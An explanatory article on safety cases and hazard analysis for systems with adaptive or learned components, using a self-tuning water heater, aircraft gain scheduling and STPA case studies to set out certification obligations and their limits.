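# Safety Cases for Systems with Adaptive Machine-Learning Components

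## Safety cases, functional safety and components that learn

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The developer of a car, an aircraft control or a medical device writes one, usually before the product enters service, and a regulator or independent assessor decides whether to accept it. Most safety cases concern systems that don't change after they are designed. When a component has learned its behaviour from data and may keep changing in use, the safety case has to cover configurations that nobody has seen yet.

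### A heater that retunes itself

Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, work through the problem on an imaginary water heater. It warms flowing water to a temperature that an operator chooses, the setpoint. Water enters at a varying rate and temperature, and leaves at the same rate so that the tank cannot overflow. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a very common kind of feedback controller, sets the power of the heating element. It works from the error e, the gap between the setpoint and the measured temperature:

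power = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The multipliers Kp, Ki and Kd are the controller's gains. Large gains can heat the water to the setpoint quickly, but they can also push it past that temperature before the power drops.

The tank, heating element and controller make up the managed system, which heats the water. The managing system monitors the managed system and changes the controller's gains. It commonly runs as a loop that records the state of the heater and the water supply, checks whether the heater is meeting its target and, if not, selects and installs a better set of gains. Each set that it could install is an adaptation option. In this case, the target is that the outflow should reach the new temperature in less than 60 seconds after the operator raises the setpoint.

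Diemert and Weber stipulate that the heater is in a dangerous state when the outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. This limit can conflict with the 60-second target. With the setpoint at 85 °C, gains that make the outflow overshoot by 6 °C for 3 seconds might well meet the target but would breach the limit.

The dangerous state is a hazard. Diemert and Weber use the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. The harm is a scald, which happens only if somebody has a hand under the tap. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so the same overheating heater carries more risk in a nursing home than on a rinsing line that nobody touches.

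Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective or control function working correctly. For example, a cut-out that switches off a heating element protects people only if it measures the temperature correctly and acts in time. Insulation around a hot pipe is not an example of functional safety, because it protects people without having to detect or respond to anything.

Harm depends on a system's surroundings, so a safety claim must specify the conditions it covers. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate safely. For the heater, it is a range of inflow temperatures and flow rates. Diemert and Weber also discuss a parcel robot that its owners might confine to fair days and a few downtown streets with regular sidewalks. A narrower domain makes safety easier to argue but the robot less useful. The domain can also change without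 warning. If the city paints some sidewalk edges red, for example, the robot may no longer detect them. Changes like this are a large part of why engineers want systems that adapt.

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from machine learning. Developers run an algorithm that adjusts the component's internal numbers (in a neural network, its weights) until the outputs fit a set of examples or score well in trials, instead of writing out its rules. In the heater, a neural network could replace the PID controller, or the managing system could use a learned rule to choose gains.

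### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case explains which claim each piece of evidence supports, and why. The evidence might be, for example, a report of a thousand simulated heating cycles. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim". Evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the series.

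Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws this as a tree. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how lower claims support a higher one, and a solution points to a piece of evidence. Here is a fragment for a heater whose gains never change, from the top down:

- Goal 1: In household use, the outflow does not exceed 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.
- Strategy: Argue over each possible cause of overheating in turn.
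- Goal 2: The controller, with its factory gains, does not cause such overheating.
- Solution: The report of simulations over the whole range of inflow temperatures and rates.

A complete case would have more goals under the strategy, covering a failed temperature sensor or a relay stuck on, and a context node defining "household use". The form is flexible. Adelard, a safety consultancy, says authors may leave out the strategy where the step is obvious. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes a simpler notation related to GSN, and some developers write the whole case as an essay.

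The older route to approval is to follow a prescribed process. For airborne software, that process long came from DO-178B, a guidance document maintained by the aeronautical association RTCA. It lists the plans, standards, tests and records a developer should produce. Rushby explained in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009) that such standards specify only the evidence, without stating why that evidence shows the aircraft is safe.

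Rushby sees merit in that as well as a defect. A prescriptive standard incorporates lessons from earlier systems and sets a minimum level of quality, while a long, complex argument can look plausible and still contain a flaw. Prescriptive standards cause problems in fields that change faster than the standards can be updated with new experience. The two approaches also have different aims. Software assurance under DO-178B establishes that the delivered code matches its specification, whereas a safety case identifies the hazards the software could cause and explains what prevents them. Developers can analyze a neural network's hazards this way even though nobody specified its individual weights.

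### How behaviour can change after approval

Suppose that a small neural network replaces the heater's PID controller. If the manufacturer trains it at the factory and ships it with fixed weights, the network is frozen, so it responds to new conditions by the same rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this "learned AI" in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, and says that developers can assure it during design. But it fits badly into ordinary engineering practice, in which designers normally break the requirements for an aircraft down into requirements for each system and each part, and justify every step. They can't justify the network's weights this way, because training sets several thousand of them and no higher requirement accounts for any particular one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) likewise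 told a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators that requirements may not fully capture the behaviour of systems that learn from data.

The manufacturer might also gather data from heaters in people's homes, retrain the network and send out the new version as a retrained release. The weights stay fixed between versions, and the FAA expects developers to assure each version, which limits how often they can update.

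With online learning, the weights change inside the heater while it runs, so there is no release step at which someone could approve each new version. ("Online" does not refer to the internet here, and the FAA uses the term "learning AI" to avoid that confusion.) The developer therefore has to give assurance about the learning process itself. The FAA still classed such systems as a research topic in 2024. The same problem can arise without a neural network, for example when an algorithm recalculates the three gains of a PID controller during operation.

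A system can also switch among settings that its developers have stored in advance. In aircraft this is called gain scheduling, which Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, called the most prevalent form of adaptive flight control then in use. Engineers design a conventional controller and work out a set of gains for each of many combinations of airspeed, altitude and aircraft configuration. In flight, the computer looks up the set that matches the current condition. The controller is fixed at any one condition, so engineers can simulate and flight-test each set under the conditions where it will be used. They can cover more conditions by adding sets, but only conditions they can list beforehand. They cannot list every way a wing might be damaged, and research on controllers that learn in flight is largely aimed at such cases.

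The heater's managing system could either choose from ten tested sets of gains or generate new ones. Diemert and Weber sort adaptations into four types by their effect on safety and on the safety case.

### Why adaptation troubles conventional certification

Conventional certification applies to a final, complete configuration that will not change in operation. Rushby writes the logical core of a safety argument in a form that makes the dependence visible:

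A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

In words, the claim C follows from the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the system S. For the heater, C is Goal 2, the assumptions include the range of inflow temperatures, and S includes the three factory gains. If the managing system installs new gains, S becomes a different system, and the simulation report no longer describes the controller in use. Goal 2 may still be true, but nobody has shown that it is true with the new gains. The developer must either establish the claim for every configuration that the managing system can reach, or arrange for each one to be checked as it arises. DO-178B gave no clear way to do either. It required complete requirements and verification against them, but the requirements for a fully adaptive controller are deliberately incomplete because some of its behaviour will depend on what happens in flight.

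Jacklin, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, examined how much of DO-178B this affects. He condensed the document into 25 topics and judged that 19 would be no harder to satisfy for adaptive software. A learning algorithm is still source code, and developers can write it to a coding standard, keep it under configuration control and log its faults like any other program. The six harder topics were software requirements, performance requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the life cycle data. The last two were harder partly because they depend on the other four.

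Requirements and performance are harder to state for adaptive controllers because the usual measures no longer work. A specification for a fixed controller can set a gain margin (how far the gain could rise before the control loop becomes unstable) and a phase margin (the equivalent limit for added lag), but both margins apply only if the gains stay constant.

The verification plan must also show that the learning reaches the right values, stably and soon enough. Jacklin illustrates the difficulty with a single artificial neuron that adds six weighted inputs into one output. Fixing the six weights takes at least six independent observations. If two accelerometers on the same wing measure nearly the same motion, their observations are not independent, and the algorithm may not settle on a solution. Sensor noise adds to the difficulty, because the real errors shrink to the size of the noise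 as the controller approaches the correct behaviour. The algorithm can then begin fitting the noise and move away again.

Testing every combination of k quantities at m values each takes mᵏ simulation runs. With five values each, three quantities need 125 runs (Jacklin prints 243, with the base and exponent swapped), and ten quantities need nearly ten million.

The division into six and nineteen is one engineer's judgement, and parts of it are out of date. Jacklin marked design and traceability as no harder, and the software safety assessment as more complex but no harder. In 2024, however, the FAA concluded that its traceability guidance does not extend to systems developed through data, and that engineers may be unable to identify the abnormal behaviour they need to begin a failure analysis. Jacklin's six harder items therefore look like a minimum for learned components.

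Some software developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every DO-178B guideline. Jacklin concedes that developers can write all the documents, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether they are good enough. The FAA and the engineers it designates had to decide that, with no approved adaptive system for comparison. Jacklin thought a developer who could not prove a controller reliable under all conditions could either narrow its task until tests could cover it or monitor it continuously in flight. An autopilot in Cirrus light aircraft suggests how much it can help to define the task modestly. It levels the wings at the press of a button, even from 75 degrees of roll, and gained certification as a tool for the pilot rather than as an automatic adaptive controller.

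According to Jacklin, the only adaptive flight control systems the FAA had approved for commercial airspace by August 2008 were based on gain scheduling. DO-178C replaced DO-178B in December 2011, and at least one aviation standard has since incorporated machine learning. The FAA describes ACAS X, the newest collision-avoidance standard, as using risk models developed through machine learning, though developers compute its logic before installation and it does not learn in flight. AOPA, an American aircraft owners' and pilots' association, reported in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation, which is consistent with the FAA's description only if ACAS X does not count as AI. The company Daedalean was then seeking FAA and EASA approval for a system that detects other aircraft visually, and its chief executive expected it to be the first certified. EASA's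 AI rules were still a proposal in September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

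## Four kinds of adaptation and what must be argued for each

Diemert and Weber classify adaptations by how much the developer can show about them before the system goes into use. Each classification covers a general kind of change, such as "change the heater's three gains", and any limits on the values. A system can have several adaptations of different types. The parcel robot might adjust its voice control to a local accent and its steering to the weather, and the developer has to classify both, even if the voice adjustment looks harmless.

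### What makes an adaptation safe

An adaptation option is safe if installing it does not lead or contribute to a hazardous state of the managed system. Switching to an option, which Diemert and Weber call the adaptation action, is safe if it does not cause or contribute to a hazard. In a safe adaptation, every option and every action is safe. Both definitions concern the managed system because only the managed system acts on the world. For example, a bad choice by the heater's managing system can scald somebody only through the heating element.

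Switching can be dangerous even between two safe options. Suppose the heater is holding its water steady at the setpoint. The error is zero, so all the power comes from the integral term, which is Ki times the error accumulated over time. If the accumulated error is 200 degree-seconds and Ki is 10 watts per degree-second, the element receives 2,000 watts. The managing system now installs gains with a Ki of 30. The accumulated error is still 200, so the power jumps to 6,000 watts although the water has not cooled. Simulations that start each set of gains from a cold tank would not show this surge. The developer can prevent it by rescaling the accumulated error during the switch.

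The four types differ in when the options exist and where the developer has shown them to be safe:

| Type | When the options are defined | Where the developer has shown them to be safe | Does the safety case change in operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, non-interference | At any time | Not needed, as they cannot affect a safety function | No |
| I, static assurance | Before deployment | Throughout the operational domain | No |
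| II, constrained assurance | Before deployment | Only under conditions attached to each option | Yes |
| III, dynamic assurance | During operation | Nowhere in advance | Yes |

### Type 0: an independent cut-off

A Type 0 adaptation does not affect any safety-critical function, and the safety case must argue that it does not interfere with one. In the heater, an independent monitor could measure the outflow temperature and, if the water exceeds 90 °C, close a valve and cut the power within 2 seconds. With this monitor in place, the managing system can set the gains to any values.

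The developer has to argue that the adaptations cannot impair the monitor, and that the monitor reliably measures and responds to overheating. Adaptations can impair a monitor in ways that are not obvious. For example, if the monitor shared a temperature sensor with the controller, a managing system that adjusted the sensor's sensitivity could corrupt both readings. The developer could also establish non-interference without a monitor, for example by running the robot's voice control on a separate computer and network from its motion control.

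Diemert and Weber say they would probably recommend the monitor for a real heater. They leave it out of their other examples so that the heater can represent systems where an independent monitor is not feasible, or where the monitor itself adapts. The parcel robot may be such a system, since no instrument as simple as a thermometer can detect the edge of the sidewalk.

### Type I: ten settings that are safe everywhere

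Here the adaptation does affect a safety function, but the developer has defined every option in advance and shown each to be safe throughout the operational domain. Diemert and Weber's example has ten sets of gains, and analysis and simulation have shown that none breaches the heater's temperature limit. The safety case, which does not change after deployment, must argue that the managing system installs only these ten, that each is safe everywhere in the domain, and that switching between them is safe.

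The number ten is arbitrary, and a Type I set may even be infinite, because one proof can cover a whole range of values. For example, a developer could allow any positive Kp but fix Ki and Kd at zero, in an idealised tank whose water mixes perfectly and whose element responds at once. The example also assumes that the inflow is always colder than the setpoint and that the setpoint is below 90 °C. The power is then Kp × e, and zero once the water reaches the setpoint. From there the incoming water can only cool the tank, so heating never carries the outflow past the setpoint, whatever the value of Kp. A real element goes on releasing heat after its power drops, so the developer would have to find and justify an upper limit on Kp. A safe option can also perform badly. Without the integral term, the outflow settles slightly below the setpoint and may never meet the 60-second target.

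A learned rule could choose among the ten sets. Diemert and Weber conclude that learning used in this way cannot affect safety, although a poor choice might make the heater slow. Their conclusion holds only if the argument about switching covers every sequence of switches. Switching rapidly between two controllers can make a control loop unstable even if each controller is stable by itself, so the developer may need to enforce a minimum time between switches.

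### Type II: ten settings that are safe under conditions

In a Type II adaptation, the developer again defines all the options, but each is safe only under stated conditions. The heater leaves the factory with option 1, a cautious set of gains that is safe for a wide range of inflows. Option 9 has large gains and is suitable only for fast inflow colder than 2 °C.

Suppose somebody installs the heater in a northern town. The managing system records the inflow for a long period, and a statistical analysis confirms with high confidence that the water is consistently fast and cold enough. The managing system then installs option 9, writes the new conditions into the safety case and adds the measurements that support them. In Rushby's notation, it has replaced the system S and added assumptions to the list on the left. Ideally the safety case is explicit, so an operator can look up which conditions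 currently apply.

The part of the case written before deployment resembles a Type I case, except that each option is safe only under its own conditions. The part that changes must argue that the surroundings meet the current option's conditions, and that the heater can cope if they stop meeting them. Diemert and Weber's text would also accept violations that are sufficiently improbable, but their summary table requires them to be impossible. Few developers could guarantee that the weather will never violate the conditions, so the text's wording is more practical.

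The 2022 definition also required each successive adaptation to tighten the conditions. When the inflow warms to 8 °C in spring, option 9 is no longer safe, but the rule forbids returning to option 1 because that would loosen the conditions. Diemert and Weber (2023) dropped the requirement in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. A system may now return to an earlier configuration if its conditions hold. Adaptations whose conditions only tighten became a special case, Type IIb.

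The relaxed definition also fits gain scheduling, because an aircraft that climbs has to come down again and then needs its low-altitude gains back.

### Type III: a network that changes itself

A neural network now replaces the PID controller, and the managing system can change the network's weights and structure, including the number and size of its layers. There are too many possible networks to list or check in advance, so the managing system tests each candidate when it arises, by running it through simulated scenarios designed to reveal hazardous behaviour. If the candidate passes, the managing system installs it and adds the simulation results to the safety case.

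Before deployment, the developer must argue that:

- the managing system switches networks safely;
- the adaptation is reasonably safe on the evidence then available, such as simulations of how the heater might adapt to different conditions;
- the procedure for judging new networks is suitable, even if it has limitations;
- the managing system will not install a network that it has judged unsafe;
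- the managing system detects and responds to changes in safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements of how well the safety case is holding up in use.

During operation, the managing system must add both evidence that the network it selected is safe and SPI data showing that the heater is still operating safely.

One SPI for the heater is the time the outflow spends within 5% of the 90 °C limit (above 85.5 °C). If this time exceeds a threshold, such as 60 seconds in the last hour, the managing system takes a fail-safe action and resets the controller's configuration. The indicator also restricts which setpoints people can use, because a setpoint of 86 °C would trip it after a minute even with perfect control.

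So far the evidence for the taxonomy is thin. In 2022 Diemert and Weber tested it only on the heater, and they acknowledged that there might be other types, or that the obligations might be incomplete or too onerous. In 2023 they also applied it to two published systems and classed both as Type III: DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security staff, and UNDERSEA, an unmanned underwater vehicle. Nobody has yet tested whether other analysts would assign the same types.

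### Where learning fits

None of the criteria involves machine learning. UNDERSEA is Type III because it generates configurations and verifies them during a mission, and this would be true whether or not any part of it learned. Learning affects the classification only through the job it does in the system.

Online learning can therefore be any of the four types. If it changes the weights of the heater's controller and nothing else prevents overheating, it is Type III. If an independent cut-off prevents overheating, the same learning is Type 0. It would be Type I if the developer could prove that every set of weights within certain bounds is safe, and could keep the learning within those bounds. If the proof held only for some inflows, it would be Type II.

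The scheme covers only changes that a system makes with little or no human intervention, so it doesn't cover a retrained release. If a heater stored several approved releases and chose among them itself, that choice would be a Type I or II adaptation.

### How much rests on the acceptance check

For Types I and II, the developer and an assessor can examine the evidence for each option before anyone uses it, but for Type III a program checks whether a network is acceptable, with no human review. This check becomes the most critical item in the safety case, since an unsafe network that passes goes straight into service. Diemert and Weber concede that some uncertainty will remain, and they include this uncertainty among the criteria that define Type III.

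Small error rates matter because the check runs so often. Suppose 1% of candidate networks are unsafe and the simulations miss 5% of those. Each candidate then has a 0.05% chance of being unsafe and passing. If the heater tests one candidate a day for ten years, and the candidates are independent, the chance that it installs at least one unsafe network is 1 − 0.9995³⁶⁵⁰, or about 84%. These percentages are invented, but a developer would have to estimate the real ones. A run of successful adaptations would not be enough to show that later ones will be safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of learned models that predict how an environment will behave, warns that one successful update is not evidence of sustained assurance, and recommends keeping a configuration the system can return to.

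The SPI detects only some of the networks that the check misses. It would detect a controller that keeps the water at around 88 °C. But a controller that usually holds the water at 80 °C and occasionally lets it reach 95 °C for 3 seconds creates the hazard long before the indicator has counted 60 seconds.

### The case for accepting the uncertainty

Diemert and Weber base their Type III obligations on an approach to deploying self-driving cars. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) starts from the common goal that a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human-driven one. Confirming this by road testing would probably take billions of miles, which is infeasible before deployment. Developers can resolve the uncertainty only by deploying the car, but they cannot justify deployment by claiming high confidence in its safety.

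A developer might record 100 million miles of road data, use it to simulate 10 billion miles, and then drive 10 million test miles without incident. An event that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from the recorded data. If there are 1,000 different kinds of event this rare, about 370 will be missing from the data, and the cars on the road will meet one of these about every 270,000 miles.

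Under a positive trust balance, the developer must still show that the expected level of risk is acceptable, but may deploy with less confidence in that estimate than traditional safety engineering requires. In exchange, the developer accepts stricter duties after deployment. The approach combines as much validation as is feasible, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation through SPIs, and a strong safety culture. The developer must investigate near misses instead of waiting for crashes. Koopman and Wagner also say that a developer may not set low initial standards because updates will fix the bugs, or neglect established practice in conventional software because good practice in machine learning is still evolving.

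Others argue that a fixed approval is a poor guarantee. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) describes safety as continual redesign, in which resilient systems are "poised to adapt". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise says that certification based only on a snapshot before deployment is poorly matched to systems whose models and surroundings change.

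These arguments support monitoring and updating more clearly than they support online learning. Koopman and Wagner were writing about cars whose developers study the feedback and issue the updates, so a whole fleet can gather evidence about one version of the software. Each Type III heater may have a different network, and its managing system resets the SPI monitoring whenever it installs a new one. A heater that adapts every day therefore never has more than a day of evidence about its current controller. The acceptance check can stay the same across all the heaters, however, so the manufacturer could estimate how much it misses by counting how often networks that passed it later came close to the limit.

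### The case for keeping online learning out

European regulators have so far excluded online learning during operation. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covered only models that are frozen when the agency approves them. Its proposed rules of November 2025 go further. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". EASA limits this restriction to the present stage. Developers would still monitor their systems in service, but would train new models offline and introduce them through a controlled and documented process.

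The FAA cautions that a system may learn something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual conditions, and so become less safe than the version the regulator first assessed. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification. Diemert and Weber themselves expect regulators and the public to be hard to persuade if a safety-critical system relies only on hazard analysis done at run time, because established standards require analysis at the design stage.

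Excluding online learning does little harm where the surroundings change slowly. If a city starts painting its sidewalks red, the robot's owner can keep it off those streets until a retrained release is ready. The harm is much greater when a wing is damaged in flight. The crew cannot wait for a release or shut the aircraft down, and the existing controller may no longer be able to fly it. An untested controller could then be the safer choice. A heater can shut down by closing its valve, so its developer has little reason to take the same risk.

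## Finding the hazards of a system that can change itself

To argue that an adaptation is safe, the developer must first find out how each hazard could arise. The heater has only one hazard, an outflow above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. It may be caused by the heating element, the controller or the managing system, and it can arise even when nothing is broken.

### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components, and the analyst lists the ways each one can fail and what each failure would do to the system. For example, the heater's relay might stick closed and leave the element on, whatever the controller commands. Analysts often rank the failures by a risk priority number, which *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes as combining a fault's probability, significance and ease of detection.

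A fault tree works downwards from the hazard and joins its possible causes with AND and OR gates. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, draw one for a drone crashing into a person. The crash results from a damaged rotor (probability 0.7 in their illustration) or a loss of control, which results from a miscalculation (0.2) or lost messages (0.5). If the three causes are independent, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.88.

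In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each thing the system is meant to do. For "less inflow", the heater's designers would ask what happens if the flow drops while the element is at full power.

Diemert and Weber criticise all three methods for assuming that hazards come from failed components. The criticism fits FMEA better than HAZOP, because a HAZOP phrase such as "less inflow" can describe a change in the water supply as easily as a fault. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. They used a version of HAZOP for computer systems, whose guide words include "early" and "late", together with a newer method described below. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or from people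 misreading the robot's state, while every component was working.

Learned components make this gap more serious. Suppose the heater's neural network learned from data in which the flow changed only gradually. Somebody opens a second tap, the flow through the heater halves at once, and the network keeps the power high for several seconds too long. The network has computed what its training led it to compute. An FMEA could include the entry "network gives wrong output", but that would not lead the designers to look for sudden drops in flow.

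### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The car industry's standard for this kind of harm is ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). In its terms, a functional insufficiency is a limitation in a component's specification or performance, and a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes it. In the example, the insufficiency is the network's slow response to sudden drops in flow, and the triggering condition is the second tap.

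*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a test for triggering conditions in simulation. The developer defines a safety measure g that is negative whenever the system breaks a safety constraint. A scenario is a triggering condition if g falls below zero at any moment during the scenario. For the heater, g could be 2 minus the number of seconds the outflow has continuously exceeded 90 °C, so 3 seconds above that temperature would bring g to −1.

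The developer must then decide what to do about each condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) works through this decision for a learned detector that finds cars in laser-ranging (LiDAR) data. The developer has chosen a detection threshold under one condition and wants to know whether the detector still meets its target for missed cars under another. If the data show that it does, the threshold can stay. If they show that it does not, the supplier can choose a separate threshold for the new condition or one that works in several. The car maker can also restrict where the car drives, or compensate elsewhere in the system. If there are too few data to decide, the developer must collect more before claiming either result.

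A separate threshold needs a signal that identifies which condition the car is in. The car would then choose among predefined options that are safe only under stated conditions, which is a Type II adaptation.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. It has four steps:

1. **Identify losses and hazards.** For the heater, the loss is a scald and the hazard is the overheated outflow.
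2. **Model the control structure.** The analyst draws each controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. A controller also has a process model, its internal picture of what it controls, which may be wrong.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst asks whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Applying full power is unsafe, for example, if it continues after the water has reached the setpoint.
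4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. The controller might continue to apply full power because the relay is stuck, but also because its temperature reading is several seconds old.

The developer then writes requirements to prevent the unsafe actions or the scenarios behind them. STPA can also help find triggering conditions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes research that used STPA to find functional insufficiencies in a lane-keeping system.

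Some experimental evidence supports STPA, though not for learned components. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students analysed safety-critical software. STPA was more effective than fault trees or FMEA, but it took longer.

### Treating the managing system as a controller

Most earlier hazard analyses of self-adaptive systems covered only the managed system and assumed that the managing system would adapt it correctly. Diemert and Weber's 2023 extension of STPA includes the managing system in the control structure. They divide the managing system into four controllers: a Monitor that collects data, an Analyzer that decides whether to adapt, a Planner that chooses the change and an Executor that makes it. All four share a store of data and models called the Knowledge, which serves as their process model. Probes carry measurements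 from the managed system, and effectors carry changes back to it.

The analyst then assigns each adaptation to one of the four types. The type determines which extra questions to ask:

- **Type 0 (cannot affect a safety function):** Could a probe or effector interfere with the managed system? A probe that requests measurements too often, for example, could use up the processor time that the controller needs.
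- **Type I (every option safe everywhere):** Could the managing system install an option outside the approved set, perhaps because the stored list is corrupt? Could an effector install an approved option incorrectly?
- **Type II (options safe under conditions):** Could the managing system install an option when its conditions do not hold? Could the Knowledge be late or wrong about the surroundings, or about which option is currently in use?
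- **Type III (options judged only in operation):** All the Type II questions apply. In addition, could the fail-safe action come late or not at all? Could the adaptation goals be out of date or conflict with one another?

### From late data to a requirement

One of the unsafe control actions Diemert and Weber found in the heater is that the Monitor updates the inflow data too late. The Analyzer then evaluates the conditions using old data, and the managing system may install the wrong gains.

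Suppose that the heater switches between the cautious option 1 and option 9, whose large gains are safe only for fast inflow colder than 2 °C. A loss scenario might run as follows:

1. On a winter morning the heater is using option 1, and water is entering fast at 1 °C.
2. Somebody opens a tap elsewhere in the building, and the inflow halves.
3. The Monitor is working through a backlog of readings, so the Knowledge still contains the old flow rate.
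4. The Analyzer concludes that the conditions for option 9 hold. The Planner selects it and the Executor installs it.
5. An operator raises the setpoint to 85 °C. The large gains carry the outflow past the setpoint, and the slow inflow brings in too little cold water to correct it quickly.
6. The outflow stays above 90 °C for 3 seconds while somebody has a hand under the tap.

Every reading was correct when the sensor took it, so a check for broken sensors would not have helped. The managing system needs to check the age of its data. The developer could write: "The managing system shall not install option 9 unless the sensor took the latest inflow reading less than 1 second ago." The system has to count the age from when the sensor took the reading, because counting from when the Monitor stored it would leave out the delay from the backlog.

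The inflow could also drop just after the switch, so a second requirement is necessary: "The managing system shall install option 1 within 1 second if the inflow no longer meets the conditions for option 9, or if the latest reading is more than 1 second old." The 1-second limits are placeholders for values that depend on how quickly the outflow can overheat after the flow drops.

Safeguards can cause problems of their own. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers, and recommends repeating STPA once the new safeguards are in the control structure. In the heater, a sensor clock that runs ahead would make old readings look fresh. The forced return to option 1 is another switch that the developer must show to be safe.

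### Three trials of the extended method

Diemert and Weber applied the method to the heater, the Delta IoT sensor network and the underwater vehicle UNDERSEA.

| Number found | Water heater (Type II) | Delta IoT (Type III) | UNDERSEA (Type III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unsafe control actions | 8 | 29 | 45 |
| Loss scenarios | 12 | 33 | 60 |
| Mitigations | 15 | 48 | 50 |

In one Delta IoT scenario, radio interference stops some sensor nodes from transmitting. The Analyzer proposes new configurations, but none satisfies all of the conflicting adaptation goals. The Planner therefore produces no plan, the network stays as it was, and security staff are not told of an incident that occurs. In an UNDERSEA scenario, one sensor slows down, and the Knowledge contains a wrong model of how the vehicle's speed affects accuracy. The managing system therefore chooses too high a speed,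 and the vehicle records inaccurate data.

The scenario counts do not measure completeness. Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action because there are too many possible combinations of causes to list. They also focused on the adaptive parts of each system and left out much of the detail of the managed system.

The trials show that two people who know the method can apply it and get plausible results. Diemert and Weber did not test whether other analysts would find the same hazards and causes, and they acknowledge that the results might differ widely. They also did not compare the extension with ordinary STPA. They argue that the extension should be at least as effective because it keeps all the original steps, but the extra questions might add work without finding anything new. They suggest a trial in which one group uses ordinary STPA and another uses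 the extension.

### Results on learned components

Ordinary STPA needs a control structure with identifiable controllers, but a single neural network may turn sensor readings directly into commands. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *RL-STPA* by dividing the task instead of the network. Their simulated delivery drone learned by trial and error to fly through a forest. They split its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, then analyzed obstacle avoidance and found four unsafe control actions: the drone might fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late or react too weakly.

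They then flew the drone past a tree in increasing wind:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues used these results to limit the drone's operational domain. They judged it safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those it was trained on.

Their own data give reasons for doubt. They had defined coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle as a hazard. The drone came that close even in calm air, where its success rate was 100%, so the success rate did not measure whether it avoided the hazard. They also flew only 20 flights in calm air, and a drone that failed on 14% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20. They planned further training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether these helped.

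Other studies have extended STPA to cover how a component learns. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) adds control actions from the development process and from inside the learned component. In the paper's own comparison, the new version found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three machine-learning systems, including one that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient. They found that STPA's steps could be used on these systems, but added a class of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. They also warned that analysts' views and assumptions affect the results, and suggested that several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

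### Reassessing risk during operation

An analysis done before deployment can identify the causes of a hazard, but their likelihood may change afterwards. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) finds that self-adaptive systems rarely use estimated risk to choose how to adapt, and argues that they should use it alongside cost and benefit.

Pekaric and colleagues recalculate a fault tree inside the managing system's loop. A safety expert draws the tree beforehand and marks the events that an attacker could also cause. Their software then adds known vulnerabilities in the components currently running and calculates the average time until the hazard occurs. They assume that the probability of an attack within 30 days equals the vulnerability's published exploit score. A score of 0.1 therefore gives a rate of −ln(0.9) ÷ 30 per day, or an average of about 285 days until an attack. Because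 such probabilities are so uncertain, they recommend using the results only to compare configurations.

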